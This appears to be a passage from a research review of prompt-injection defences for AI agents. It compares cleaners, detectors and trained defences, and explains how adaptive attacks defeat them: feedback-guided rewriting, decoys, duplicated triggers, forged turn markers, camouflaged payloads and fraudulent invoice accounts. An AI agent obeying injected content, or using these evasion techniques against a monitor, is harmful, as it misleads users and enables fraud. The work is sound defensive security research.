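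A false flag does less harm in CausalArmor than in a system that blocks the action, because the agent can still make the payment if the sanitiser leaves account A in place. However, an agent that routinely pays invoices would trigger the sanitiser constantly. The choice between A and B would then depend on the language model that rewrites the email, and CausalArmor does not check the rewritten text.

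### CodeSentinel: a parser and three estimates

CodeSentinel, published in June 2026, protects coding assistants that read code from outside sources. An attacker can hide a payload in a comment, a text string, a variable name or a decoy block, which is code that draws the model's attention but does little or nothing in the program. CodeSentinel parses the code into a syntax tree, whose nodes are the code's grammatical parts, and scores the nodes that could contain a payload.

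CodeSentinel scores the nodes in three stages, and a node flagged in one stage skips the later ones. The first stage looks for known attack phrases, odd characters, and conspicuous blocks with little connection to the rest of the program. The second uses a local language model to find nodes containing improbable tokens. The third replaces a node with something neutral and measures how much the local model's prediction changes, to catch natural-looking names that mislead the model. CodeSentinel then edits the flagged nodes in a copy of the code, and the assistant reads the copy.

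In the default mode, *CodeSentinel* does not claim that the edited code behaves like the original. A stricter mode, for languages with suitable rewriting tools, renames variables consistently, parses the result again and rejects any edit that breaks the syntax. It removes a decoy block only when an analysis proves that the program can never reach it. The system therefore combines exact answers with estimates:

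| Question | How CodeSentinel answers it |
|---|---|
| Where are the comments, strings and names? | Exactly, with a parser |
| Is a particular comment or name malicious? | By estimate, using scores and thresholds |
| Is the edited code valid? | Exactly, with a parser, in the strict mode |
| Can a decoy block ever run? | By proof in the strict mode, otherwise by estimate |

Proving that a decoy block can never run guarantees that removing it does not change what the program does. It does not show that the block was an attack or that the rest of the code is harmless. No analysis can determine for every program which code can run, so an attacker could put a decoy behind a condition that is never true in practice but that the analysis cannot rule out. The strict mode would have to leave that block in place.

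CodeSentinel reports its detection results as F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious nodes found with the share of flagged nodes that are malicious. If the two shares are equal, an F1 of 0.80 means that the system misses one in five malicious nodes and that one in five of its flags is false. CodeSentinel averaged 0.80 over six families of attacks, compared with 0.70 for the next best defence, CodeGarrison. Its scores ranged from 0.90 for INSEC, which inserts optimised strings into parts of the code that do nothing, to 0.66 for CoTDeceptor, which disguises code to mislead a model's step-by-step reasoning.

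These detection errors let some attacks through. With three commercial models, attacks succeeded 18% to 27% of the time before cleaning and 6% to 8% afterwards. Among harmless programs from MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the same share compiled after cleaning, but the share that passed their tests fell by 6.2 percentage points. A syntax check cannot detect this loss because the programs still compile.

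Attacks designed to evade CodeSentinel lowered its detection score further. Flooding the code with surprising but harmless nodes lowered it from 0.82 to 0.74, and disguising the trigger's surroundings lowered it to 0.66. Placing identical copies of the trigger in several places did the most damage, lowering the score to 0.62. Neutralising one copy leaves the others working, so each copy appears to have little influence. The paper labels these scores F1 in the text but AUROC, a different measure, in the table. It does not report how often these attacks then misled an assistant.

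Copying could work against CausalArmor for the same reason. If two emails both ask for payment to account B, removing either one leaves the other in place, so both get lower influence scores. *CausalArmor* reports good results on instructions split across several turns, but that case is easier. If every fragment is necessary, removing any one stops the attack, so each gets a high score. An attacker who can send one email can usually send two, so the copying attack would be easy to test.

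### What a program can check exactly

A parser can check exactly whether code is syntactically valid, because a grammar defines valid syntax completely and the author's intentions make no difference. A few other properties can also be checked exactly, including the absence of listed strings and conformity to a schema, which specifies the fields in a record and the values each may take.

Even when a property is exact, an edit meant to enforce it can fail. Suppose a website deletes every occurrence of `<script>` from its visitors' comments, and someone submits `<scr<script>ipt>`. The filter deletes the inner tag, which joins the outer pieces into a new `<script>`. The filter that produced `../` failed in the same way. GitHub's *Incomplete multi-character sanitization*, part of the documentation for its code-scanning tool, describes the same mistake with HTML comment markers.

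One repair is to repeat the deletion until the text stops changing. This has to end, because every pass that changes the text shortens it. The final text cannot contain `<script>`, since another pass would have deleted it. GitHub also suggests matching single characters instead of whole tags. Deleting every `<` works in one pass, because a single character has no pieces that could rejoin.

Escaping every `<` also works, and it loses no text. However, the program must also escape the escape character itself. GitHub's *Incomplete string escaping or encoding* describes programs that put a backslash before each quotation mark but don't escape backslashes already in the text. If an attacker types a backslash and then a quotation mark, the program adds a second backslash between them. The first backslash escapes the second, so the quotation mark works as usual.

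Which characters need escaping depends on where the text will go. GitHub's *Incomplete HTML attribute sanitization* describes programs that escape only `<` and `>`. This doesn't protect text inside an HTML attribute, because a quotation mark can end the attribute. The check is still exact, but the programmer has chosen the wrong property to check there.

Chat models have special markers too. Each turn of a conversation begins with a reserved token, and the tokeniser, which converts text into tokens, normally produces that token whenever the marker's written form appears, even inside an email. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, found this behaviour in all 256 chat tokenisers they examined. They propose a separate encoder for message text that cannot produce a reserved token from any string. This guarantee doesn't depend on a list of dangerous strings, and the encoder leaves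 the email's wording unchanged.

Filters that strip, mask or escape the markers also blocked all 16,415 altered versions that Yang and colleagues generated, but they damage legitimate text. When asked to copy, count or edit the markers, models answered 2.2% of questions correctly after stripping, 24.1% after escaping and 59.9% with the new encoder.

The encoder gives an exact guarantee about tokens, but that did not always protect the model. Averaged over five models, a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with an ordinary tokeniser and 92.8% with the new encoder. A misspelled imitation of the marker, which never produced a reserved token, succeeded 93% of the time under every defence. The models were responding mainly to text that looked like the start of a turn.

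The guarantee helped more in other cases. The success rate of forged tool results fell from 33.1% to 7.4%, although almost all of that improvement came from one model. When the system prompt told Llama 3.1 8B to treat the user's message as data, forged turns still succeeded 98.3% of the time with the ordinary tokeniser, compared with 50% with the new encoder. However, the success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68%.

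A schema can be stricter because it can exclude sentences entirely. The firm could require each invoice record to contain only an amount, a date and a 20-digit account number. A program can check that a record fits, and a command in English would fail that check. However, account B fits the schema as well as account A, and adding a free-text field for comments would allow sentences again.

### Why "contains no instruction" has no exact test

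English grammar does not separate instructions from information, and some of the payloads that got past SIC were worded entirely as information. *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that examines an agent's actions, also objects to judging text by its content, on the grounds that the security failure occurs when the agent acts on the text.

CommandSans was trained on labels from GPT-4. Its designers reviewed 100 samples from each labelling run and found that less than 5% of the labels were wrong. No program could give the correct labels, so the review compared the designers' judgement with GPT-4's. A tagger that reproduced GPT-4's labels perfectly would also repeat its mistakes.

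One could instead define an instruction as any text that changes what the agent does, which a program can test by running the agent with and without the text. This definition would also include account A on a genuine invoice, which is the problem that Ahad and colleagues found with influence scores. The result would also apply only to one request in one context, so it might not hold for the next user's request.

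Repeating the removal until nothing changes does not solve this either. If an operator ran CommandSans on its own output until it deleted nothing more, the operator would know for certain only that the tagger finds nothing to delete in the final text. The loop that deletes `<script>` ends with a text free of that string because the filter matches the string every time. But if the tagger finds nothing to delete in an email that contains a payload, the loop ends after one pass with the payload still there.

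## Attackers who adjust to the check: tests of PromptArmor and tool-output firewalls

A payload that a checker misses may be rare in a benchmark but easy to find for an attacker who can keep trying. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object in *The Attacker Moves Second* that developers mostly test their defences with attack texts that predate the defence, or with generic search programs given little compute. A real attacker can study the defence first and write an attack designed to get past it.

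PromptArmor and a tool-output firewall called the Sanitizer both use a language model to clean text. Attack success rates were close to zero for both on standard benchmarks, but much higher when the attacks were written to get past them.

### Propose, observe, revise

In an adaptive test, the attacker submits a text, sees what the system does with it, revises it and tries again. The attacker can be a person or a program.

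Seeing the checker's verdict helps an attacker because an injected text must both pass the check and get the main model to act on it. Wording that helps with one often hurts with the other, since an urgent command is more persuasive but also easier to detect. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed doesn't know which way to revise it, but a visible verdict shows whether the check was the reason. If the invoice assistant returns an error, the check caught the email and the next version should be less conspicuous. If the assistant accepts the email but still pays account A, the next version should be more forceful.

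*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing prompt injection defences, includes a search built on this logic. An attacking language model rewrites an injected prompt using ten strategies, such as presenting it as an author's note. If none of the rewrites works, the search keeps one candidate per strategy and revises each over several rounds. The attacking model makes the text stealthier if the defence detected or removed it, and more commanding if the main model ignored it. When it's unclear which happened, the attacking model has to infer the cause from the system's response. The search doesn't need the defence's weights, and the attacking model had only 4 billion parameters.

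Averaged over 13 datasets, the search compared as follows with a fixed template that combines several known tricks:

| Defence | Fixed template succeeds | Search succeeds | Score on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 74% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 74% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 74% |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 72% |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 55% |
| SecAlign++ | 7% | 21% | 58% |
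| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 15% |

PISanitizer, the attention-based system from the same research group, had the largest drop. It relies on effective commands attracting heavy attention, but the search evidently found commands that worked without being removed. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack but rejected most of the clean documents. SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections, withstood the attacks better than the cleaners but scored 16 points lower than the undefended model on clean tasks.

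The search used better wording and more attempts than the template, as well as feedback, so the table can't show how much the feedback alone contributed.

### Two cleaners that scored near zero

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argued in *PromptArmor* that an ordinary language model can find and remove injected text with a carefully designed prompt. The model decides whether a tool's output contains an injection and, if so, copies out the injected passage. A program then deletes that passage. Because the model may change spacing or punctuation while copying, the program looks for the same words in the same order and allows any characters between them. The cleaned text goes to the agent without a second check, so if the model copies out only half of the payload, the agent still receives the rest.

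Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on 629 AgentDojo scenarios with four attack templates, and counted an attack as successful if any of the four worked. Without a defence, 54.5% succeeded. With PromptArmor, the rate was at most 0.47% when GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini did the cleaning, and 6.84% when the older GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4.1, which was also the agent's model, followed injected instructions in more than half of the undefended scenarios, but removed almost all such instructions when its task was to look for them. They also reported that PromptArmor withstood attacks designed to circumvent it, and recommended it as a standard baseline.

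*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests the Sanitizer. Like SIC, it rewrites every tool result before the agent reads it, but unlike SIC it also receives the user's request, which gives it some basis for deciding what to keep. It has no canary, and no detector checks the rewritten text.

With GPT-4o as the agent, the Sanitizer produced these attack success rates on four benchmarks:

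| Benchmark | No defence | With the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench, with added data-stealing attacks | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but this is true of only two. On AgentDojo, the share of clean tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. They examined nine tasks that failed repeatedly with the Sanitizer and found that it had removed necessary information in two. In the other seven, the agent had the information it needed but made a mistake.

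### What was wrong with the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found errors in three of the benchmarks, and some of these errors exaggerated the harm done by attacks. They did not take their own scores as proof of a strong defence.

AgentDojo sometimes places an injection by overwriting content that the task needs. In one case, it replaces the items and amounts on a bill the agent has to pay, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attacker. Another task asks the agent to send someone a summary. The scoring program requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message scores zero. After fixes for problems like these, an undefended agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

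Agent Security Bench adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection, even if the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence dropped from 73.6% to 9.25%, so most of the original attacks had succeeded because of the benchmark's design. The utility score was also unreliable, because an agent could earn full marks by calling every available tool.

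InjecAgent does not measure utility at all. A defence that deleted every tool result would therefore look perfect.

Their main criticism is that the attacks tend to use fixed tags and trigger phrases that a language model easily recognises. A cleaner can score 0% on such texts and still be unable to handle an injection that looks like part of the document.

### The staged attack

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked both cleaners in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using each later stage only where the previous one had failed. Stage 1 used a standard AgentDojo attack. Stage 2 used seven fixed templates that disguise the injection as trustworthy metadata, sometimes next to an obviously malicious decoy. In stage 3, a language model that had been told about the defence revised the injection over ten rounds, using feedback and examples of earlier successes and failures.

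| Cleaner | Stage 1 | Added in stage 2 | Added in stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8% | 64% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30% |

Nearly all of PromptArmor's failures came before the search began. The stage 2 templates avoided looking like the usual attacks but didn't adapt to PromptArmor's responses. The decoys may have helped the attacks because a cleaner can remove an obvious command and still miss a disguised one, as with SIC's canary.

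Bhagwatkar and colleagues say the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole tool result, so it doesn't first have to recognise and copy out the injected passage. This fits the earlier comparison of SIC and PromptArmor on terminal tasks, where rewriting every text also suppressed more instructions. But the Sanitizer's designers wrote this attack themselves and tested it in one environment. They also say they could not fully reproduce the published results of some of the defences they compared, including PromptArmor.

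### PromptArmor in other tests

Other groups measured PromptArmor in 2026, mostly with fixed attacks, and their results vary widely. Geng and colleagues ran it on six existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Attack succeeds, no defence | With PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 29% | 5% |
| AgentDojo | 42% | 6% |
| AgentDyn | 40% | 1% |
| WASP (web pages) | 37% | 37% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 44% | 31% |
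| SEP | 72% | 69% |

The 1% on AgentDyn came with a fall in utility from 56% to 6%. AgentDyn's tasks require the agent to act on what it finds in outside data, so a cleaner that removes too much leaves the agent unable to continue. On WASP, PromptArmor had no measurable effect on attacks or utility.

Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Study Reconsidered*, tested PromptArmor in a different setting, where developers have a model write questions and answers about a document and then train another model on them. If the document contains an instruction, the model writing the answers tends to obey it. Across six models and 17 types of instruction, the models obeyed 87.7% of the time on average without a defence and 66.3% with PromptArmor. A filter that deletes sentences and paragraphs matching a list of keywords and patterns reduced this to 12.6%, without deleting any clean text.

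This does not make the keyword filter the better defence in general. The inserted passages included refusal templates and imitation policy blocks, whose phrasing is easy to match with a list of patterns. An attacker who knew the list could avoid those patterns, but the test did not include one.

Datta and colleagues, who designed a competing cleaner, tested PromptArmor with an 8-billion-parameter model doing the cleaning. In part of the Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 100% of the time, so PromptArmor did no better than having no defence.

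The cleaner model probably explains part of the disagreement. In the original tests, GPT-3.5 missed 15.7% of contaminated texts, while the newer models missed less than 0.5%. PromptArmor's results also depend on its instructions. Shi and colleagues found that simpler prompts made it ineffective, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that it uses different system messages for different benchmarks. Operators who use PromptArmor with another model or on other documents therefore can't assume that the original error rates will hold.

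### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original reports had given success rates near zero for the majority.

They used four kinds of search:

- Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. Nasr and colleagues consider these unreliable for language models, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.
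- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it according to how the defended system responds.
- Genetic search varies the most successful texts, as in the strongest test of SIC.
- For human red-teaming, they held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, make the user's request more prominent. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but genetic search raised the success rate above 95% against both defences. Human participants also produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's task, so emphasising the user's request did not help.

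RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds a protective prompt that an optimiser has tuned against earlier attacks. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat it 98% of the time, and those using gradient search beat it 96% of the time. The protection gained from tuning evidently did not extend to new attacks.

Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out scoring errors. They chose a benchmark and a search method separately for each defence, so their figures can't be used to rank the 12 defences. The same kind of genetic search succeeded only 15% of the time against SIC, so the figures also don't imply that every defence fails equally under search.

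Nasr and colleagues argue that skilled people routinely find attacks on language models that automated searches miss. An automated search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure. Researchers came to rely on automated tests in earlier work on image classifiers, where simple algorithms found attacks far more reliably than any person could.

### Trained attackers and 800 attempts

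However, automated attackers are improving. *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against a particular defence, and its seven targets include PromptArmor, PIGuard and DataSentinel.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used PISmith on Meta-SecAlign, a method that trains the main model to ignore injected instructions. They trained a separate attacker for each defended model and allowed it ten attempts at each new task. On a 27-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the trained attacker succeeded in 94% of SEP tasks, compared with 2.9% for fixed templates.

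Their own method, SecPO, trains the main model on injections that an automated search has already optimised. PISmith's success rate against it was 1.8%. SecPO doesn't clean or check text, but the way Chen and colleagues tested it would suit a cleaner equally well. They report the share of tasks in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeds. On AgentDojo, using genetic search, the difference from the usual measure was large:

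| Training of the main model | Fixed attack succeeds | At least one of 800 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO | 0% | 8.8% |

Meta-SecAlign looks almost as secure as SecPO against fixed attacks, but after 800 attempts it looks almost the same as the model with no special training. The search used a subset of 80 tasks, so 8.8% is seven tasks, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 17%.

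The 800 attempts on a task vary the wording but not the goal, which an attacker can also change. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed goals unrelated to the user's task with goals close to a correct answer, such as a workshop announcement that is accurate except for the starting time. With three attempts per task and no search, the success rate against a larger Meta-SecAlign model rose from 3.2% with the unrelated goals to 36.7% with the close ones. A defence can therefore withstand a long search for one outcome and still be vulnerable to another.

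### What no successes and small rates allow

Suppose a defence stops all 144 attacks in a test, the number of banking scenarios in one of the SIC experiments. If each attack had an independent chance p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes would be

(1 − p)^144.

This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/144), or about 2.1%, so a true rate of about 2% is still possible at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. For PromptArmor's best result, with no successful attacks in 629 scenarios, it gives about 0.5%. This figure is optimistic because many of those scenarios combine the same few injected goals with different user tasks, so they are not really independent.

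Small rates add up over repeated attempts. With a 1% chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87%. A defence could therefore block all 144 attacks in a test and still usually fail within 100 attempts.

Neither calculation covers an attacker who searches for a text that works. The bound of 2% applies to new attacks of the same kind as those in the test, but an attacker who searches will switch to another kind as soon as it works better. The 63% holds only if every attempt has the same chance of success and the attacker learns nothing from failure. A calculation like this can be far off. Against Meta-SecAlign, fixed templates succeeded 2.9% of the time on SEP. At that rate, at least one of ten independent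 attempts would succeed about 25% of the time, but PISmith succeeded 94% of the time. Once an attacker has found a text that works, they can also send it again, and its chance of success may be close to 100%.

The formula can also overstate the risk. At 2.2% per attempt, 800 independent attempts would succeed at least once on practically every AgentDojo task, but the search against Meta-SecAlign failed on about a fifth of them. Some tasks are probably hard to attack even without a defence, since the search failed on almost as many with the undefended model. Attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which is another reason to measure repeated attacks instead of calculating their effect from a single-attempt rate.

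### Attack cost, query limits and hidden verdicts

Defenders can object that these tests are too generous to the attacker. An outsider who emails invoices to a firm may get only a few attempts and never learn what the check decided. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stress that beating the Sanitizer took a stronger attacker with more resources. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set resources aside and ask whether a defence can be beaten at all. They note that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can beat within a day is not secure in the way encryption is. A firm deciding whether to deploy a cleaner also needs to know how many resources an attack would take.

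The published query counts support the defenders in some cases. GCG makes 256,000 queries (512 in each of 500 steps) to optimise a 20-token suffix, which any sensible limit on a live system would prevent. Searches that write ordinary sentences need far fewer queries. Successful attacks on SIC took a median of 126, and Chen and colleagues stopped at 800. A firm would probably notice 126 strange invoices from one sender, but an attacker could send one invoice to each of 126 firms that use the same assistant. The stage 2 attacks on PromptArmor needed only seven templates, few enough to fit within most limits.

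Hiding the verdict would also help some defences more than others. Before the staged attack used any feedback, PromptArmor had already failed in 72% of cases and the Sanitizer in 12.5%. The stage with feedback raised the Sanitizer's figure to 30%. If hiding the verdict made that stage useless, it would prevent more than half of the successful attacks on the Sanitizer but almost none of those on PromptArmor. The stage might still be of some use, though, because the attacker in that stage also knew how the defence worked. Some results are also hard to hide, since the owner of account B can see whether the money has arrived.

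Attackers can also practise elsewhere, where a query limit on the firm's own assistant would not restrict them. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, PISmith made only ten attempts per task, but it had already made about 15,000 in training (ten passes over 100 examples, with 15 attempts at each example per pass). None of those training attempts had to involve the tasks it later attacked. PromptArmor consists of a commercially available model, a published prompt and a deletion program, so an attacker can build a copy and read every verdict.

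## Injected claims that read as ordinary content

An attacker who can't get a command past a checker can use a false claim instead. Suppose someone breaks into a supplier's mailbox and sends a firm an ordinary-looking invoice. The invoice number, amount and due date are correct, but the bank account is the attacker's. The email contains no hidden text and no instructions. When an employee asks the assistant to pay today's invoices, it sends the money to the attacker's account.

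*SPA* (2026), which proposes a way to control how information flows through an agent, classes this as an attack on data flow. The agent takes the steps the user intended, but with a value the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner. A planted "correction" changes the total, so the agent uses the right tool and recipient but sends the wrong amount.

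### Keeping the meaning or removing the payload

If a rewriter preserves meaning perfectly, N(x) makes the same claims as x. A main model that acts on those claims and not on their wording will then do the same thing with either text. For example, a paraphrase of the altered invoice still names account B.

To stop the payment, the rewriter has to delete or change the account number, which changes the invoice's content. SPILLWAY's rule of replacing any claim that a payee's account has changed would stop this fraud if the email announced the change, but it would also remove genuine announcements from suppliers, who do sometimes change banks. The same conflict arises when someone rewrites a poisoned training set.

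The argument is idealised, because real paraphrases lose some meaning and real models respond to tone and emphasis as well as content. Rewriting can therefore still weaken a payload that contains no obvious command.

### Payloads that depend on phrasing

*Blind Spots in the Guard* (Pai, 2026) studies domain-camouflaged injections, which are payloads written in the vocabulary and tone of the surrounding document. An obvious payload in an earnings report might tell the agent to ignore its instructions and recommend selling. The camouflaged version reads like an analyst's remark that rising expenses and pressure on margins make selling the appropriate recommendation.

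Pai's detector was a language model whose prompt included three obvious injections and two clean documents as examples. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught 93.8% of obvious payloads but 9.7% of camouflaged ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it caught 100% and 55.6%. The Llama detector labelled 118 of the 122 camouflaged payloads it missed as clean with high confidence, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would have caught very few of them. Adding one camouflaged example per subject area to the prompt raised detection of camouflaged payloads to 90.4% with Gemini, but only to 19.4% with Llama.

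A follow-up study by Pai (2026), *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks*, tested whether rewriting helps when detection fails. It used three models as agents on 45 tasks, split equally among financial, legal and general documents. Each task had a malicious goal, such as producing a wrong risk rating. In the paraphrasing condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the document in neutral language before the agent read it, much as ChatGPT had rewritten prompts in the early tests against GCG suffixes.

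Paraphrasing reduced the success rate of camouflaged attacks on all three agents, from 21.1% to 3.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 14.4% to 4.4% on Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 22.2% to 10% on Llama 3.1 8B. The agents also completed more of their legitimate tasks. Each rate comes from 90 trials, so the 3.3% is three successful attacks, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 9%.

In one trial, a document described a fund's risk as medium-high, and a planted comment called this overly conservative and put the risk at low. Without a defence, Gemini answered "low". When the document was paraphrased first, Gemini answered "medium-high" and cited the fund's concentrated positions. Pai attributes the improvement to the paraphraser removing the authoritative phrasing while keeping the facts. But Pai also notes that the paraphrased documents contained less than the originals. The paraphraser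 may therefore have dropped some of the planted claims, and the study doesn't separate this effect from the change in phrasing.

In either case, the original document still contained the evidence for the right answer, and the agent could use that evidence once the rewrite had neutralised the planted comment. The altered invoice doesn't mention account A, so a neutral rewrite leaves account B as the agent's only option.

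Pai reports that financial documents resisted the defences most and suggests that financial writing is full of authoritative recommendations, which survive a neutral rewrite. The combined results for the three agents give only partial support to this:

| Type of document | Attacks that succeed, no defence | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 27 of 90 | 7 of 90 |
| Legal | 13 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
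| General | 12 of 90 | 5 of 90 |

Before paraphrasing, far more attacks succeeded on financial documents than on the other two types, but paraphrasing stopped about three-quarters of them, a larger share than for the others. The numbers of remaining successes (seven, four and five) are too close to need an explanation. Attacks on financial documents did survive some of the other defences. For example, marking the document as untrusted left the success rate on Gemini's financial tasks at 30%.

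The payloads were fixed and the documents were synthetic. Nobody searched for payloads that survive the paraphraser, and Pai leaves open whether attackers could write them. The absolute success rates are also unstable. On the same 45 tasks, camouflaged attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 65.9% of the time in the first study and 21.1% in the second. The comparison between defences within the second study is more reliable than any single rate, and it is reasonable evidence that rewriting helps when a payload depends on its wording.

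### Checking the output against its source

A developer worried about lost information might compare each rewrite with the original and reject any that changes the meaning. This check would also reject rewrites that remove an injected claim.

*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a check of this kind for a different purpose. The system turns written access policies, which state who may do what with which data, into a graph of permissions that software can enforce. One model first rewrites ambiguous sentences, and another checks that each rewrite has kept the meaning. If a rewrite fails, the system uses the original sentence. This makes sense for honest policies, but if an attacker had planted a sentence granting themselves access, a rewrite that dropped the grant should fail the check, and the system would restore the grant.

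After extraction, a verifier tests the finished graph against the policy. Among other things, it checks that the graph reflects every sentence in the policy and that every permission in the graph has a source sentence. Habib and colleagues made 918 deliberate changes to finished graphs, and the verifier caught 99.7% of them, including every permission added without a source.

They then attacked the document instead of the graph, planting 24 sentences in the policy of a conference-management system. Some openly granted a permission, some did so indirectly, and some contained embedded instructions. Sixteen produced the permission the attacker wanted, and nineteen produced a well-formed permission of some kind. The verifier accepts all nineteen by construction, because each has a source sentence, the one the attacker planted.

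An extraction can match its source even if the source is dishonest. The verifier can trace a permission to a sentence in the policy, but it can't check whether the person who wrote that sentence had the right to grant the permission. A more accurate extractor would probably make the problem worse, because it would more reliably encode permissions that someone has planted openly in the policy.

The verifier also checks for permissions that contradict a prohibition, which could expose some planted sentences. The conference policy contained no prohibitions, so this check could not apply. An invoice checker could similarly flag an email that named both accounts, but an attacker who writes the whole email can keep it consistent.

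Habib and colleagues assume that policy authors act in good faith, and they intend for an expert to review the output. They call a graph that passes their checks "structurally validated, not semantically certified".

### Measuring what a defence throws away

The opposite mistake is to ignore lost content. An attack success rate is the same whether a model handles a suspicious sentence as data or silently drops it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that distinguishes the two. It tests main models and their built-in defences, not separate rewriters, but rewriting involves the same choice about what to keep.

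SecFid has 1,168 examples of translation, editing, counting and extraction. In one extraction task, the model has to list the universities mentioned in a document, and someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford University is in. If the answer contains "California", the model answered the inserted question. If the list includes Stanford, the model treated the question as data. If Stanford is missing, the model ignored it.

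Security is the share of outputs in which the model didn't obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share in which it didn't ignore the inserted text. None of the 48 configurations scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. On the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the defences had different results. DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt, and ASIDE changes the model's architecture to separate instructions from data.

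| Defence on Llama 3.1 8B | Security | Fidelity | Insertion treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| ASIDE | 94.3% | 75.3% | 39.6% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look equally safe by attack success, but DefensiveTokens ignored the insertion about twice as often.

The fidelity score overstates how often a model treats the insertion as data, because it also counts refusals and incoherent answers as successes. ASIDE scores 75.3% but treated the insertion as data in only 39.6% of cases. By this stricter measure, SecAlign improved on the undefended model in both respects, so the trade-off is less uniform than the headline scores suggest. Further training can also reduce the trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained SecAlign to prefer treating insertions as data over ignoring them, and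 ignoring them over obeying them. On editing tasks, which the training left out, the share of insertions treated as data rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and the model obeyed fewer than 1%.

SecFid's insertions are harmless as long as the model treats them as data, so a model could in principle score perfectly on both measures. The altered invoice is harder to handle because the attacker wants the model to treat account B as data, and copying the email faithfully carries out the attack.

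The system then has to choose between keeping a suspicious passage and dropping it. If α is the probability that the passage is unsafe, C_sec the cost of letting an attack through and C_fid the cost of losing a genuine passage, Hermon and colleagues show that dropping it is better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If a fraudulent payment costs a firm 50 times as much as a lost passage, the firm should drop anything with more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. A translator for whom a lost sentence is four times as bad as an attack should keep anything with less than an 80% chance of being unsafe. The rule needs a reasonable estimate of α, but Pai's Llama detector gave high confidence scores to nearly all its misses on camouflaged payloads.

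### The same email under different requests

How a system should treat a sentence depends on the user's purpose. If an email contains "pay account B", a translation tool should translate the sentence, while a payment assistant should not obey it. A checker that receives only the email can't determine which case applies.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested such claims with 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in a single clause. In one version, the clause claims that the recipient's email assistant already has authority to send a confirmation, while in the other, the sender says only that an automated reply would be fine. Two versions of the Prompt Guard classifier, which read the emails without the user's request, could hardly tell them apart. They ranked the email with the false claim above a neutral one 43% and 59% of the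 time, where guessing would give 50%.

This is weaker evidence against text-only checkers than it seems, because Prompt Guard detects the typical language of injections, which the researchers deliberately kept out of the emails. A model told to look for claims of prior authorisation could probably sort most of the pairs correctly, but it couldn't determine whether a claim was true or whether the user wanted a reply sent.

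In the test of agents, the user's request affected whether the model sent an email far more than the clause did. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly sent an email in about half the cases where the user had asked only for a summary, and correctly sent one in over 97% of the cases where the user had authorised replies. Changing the clause moved these rates by at most about four percentage points.

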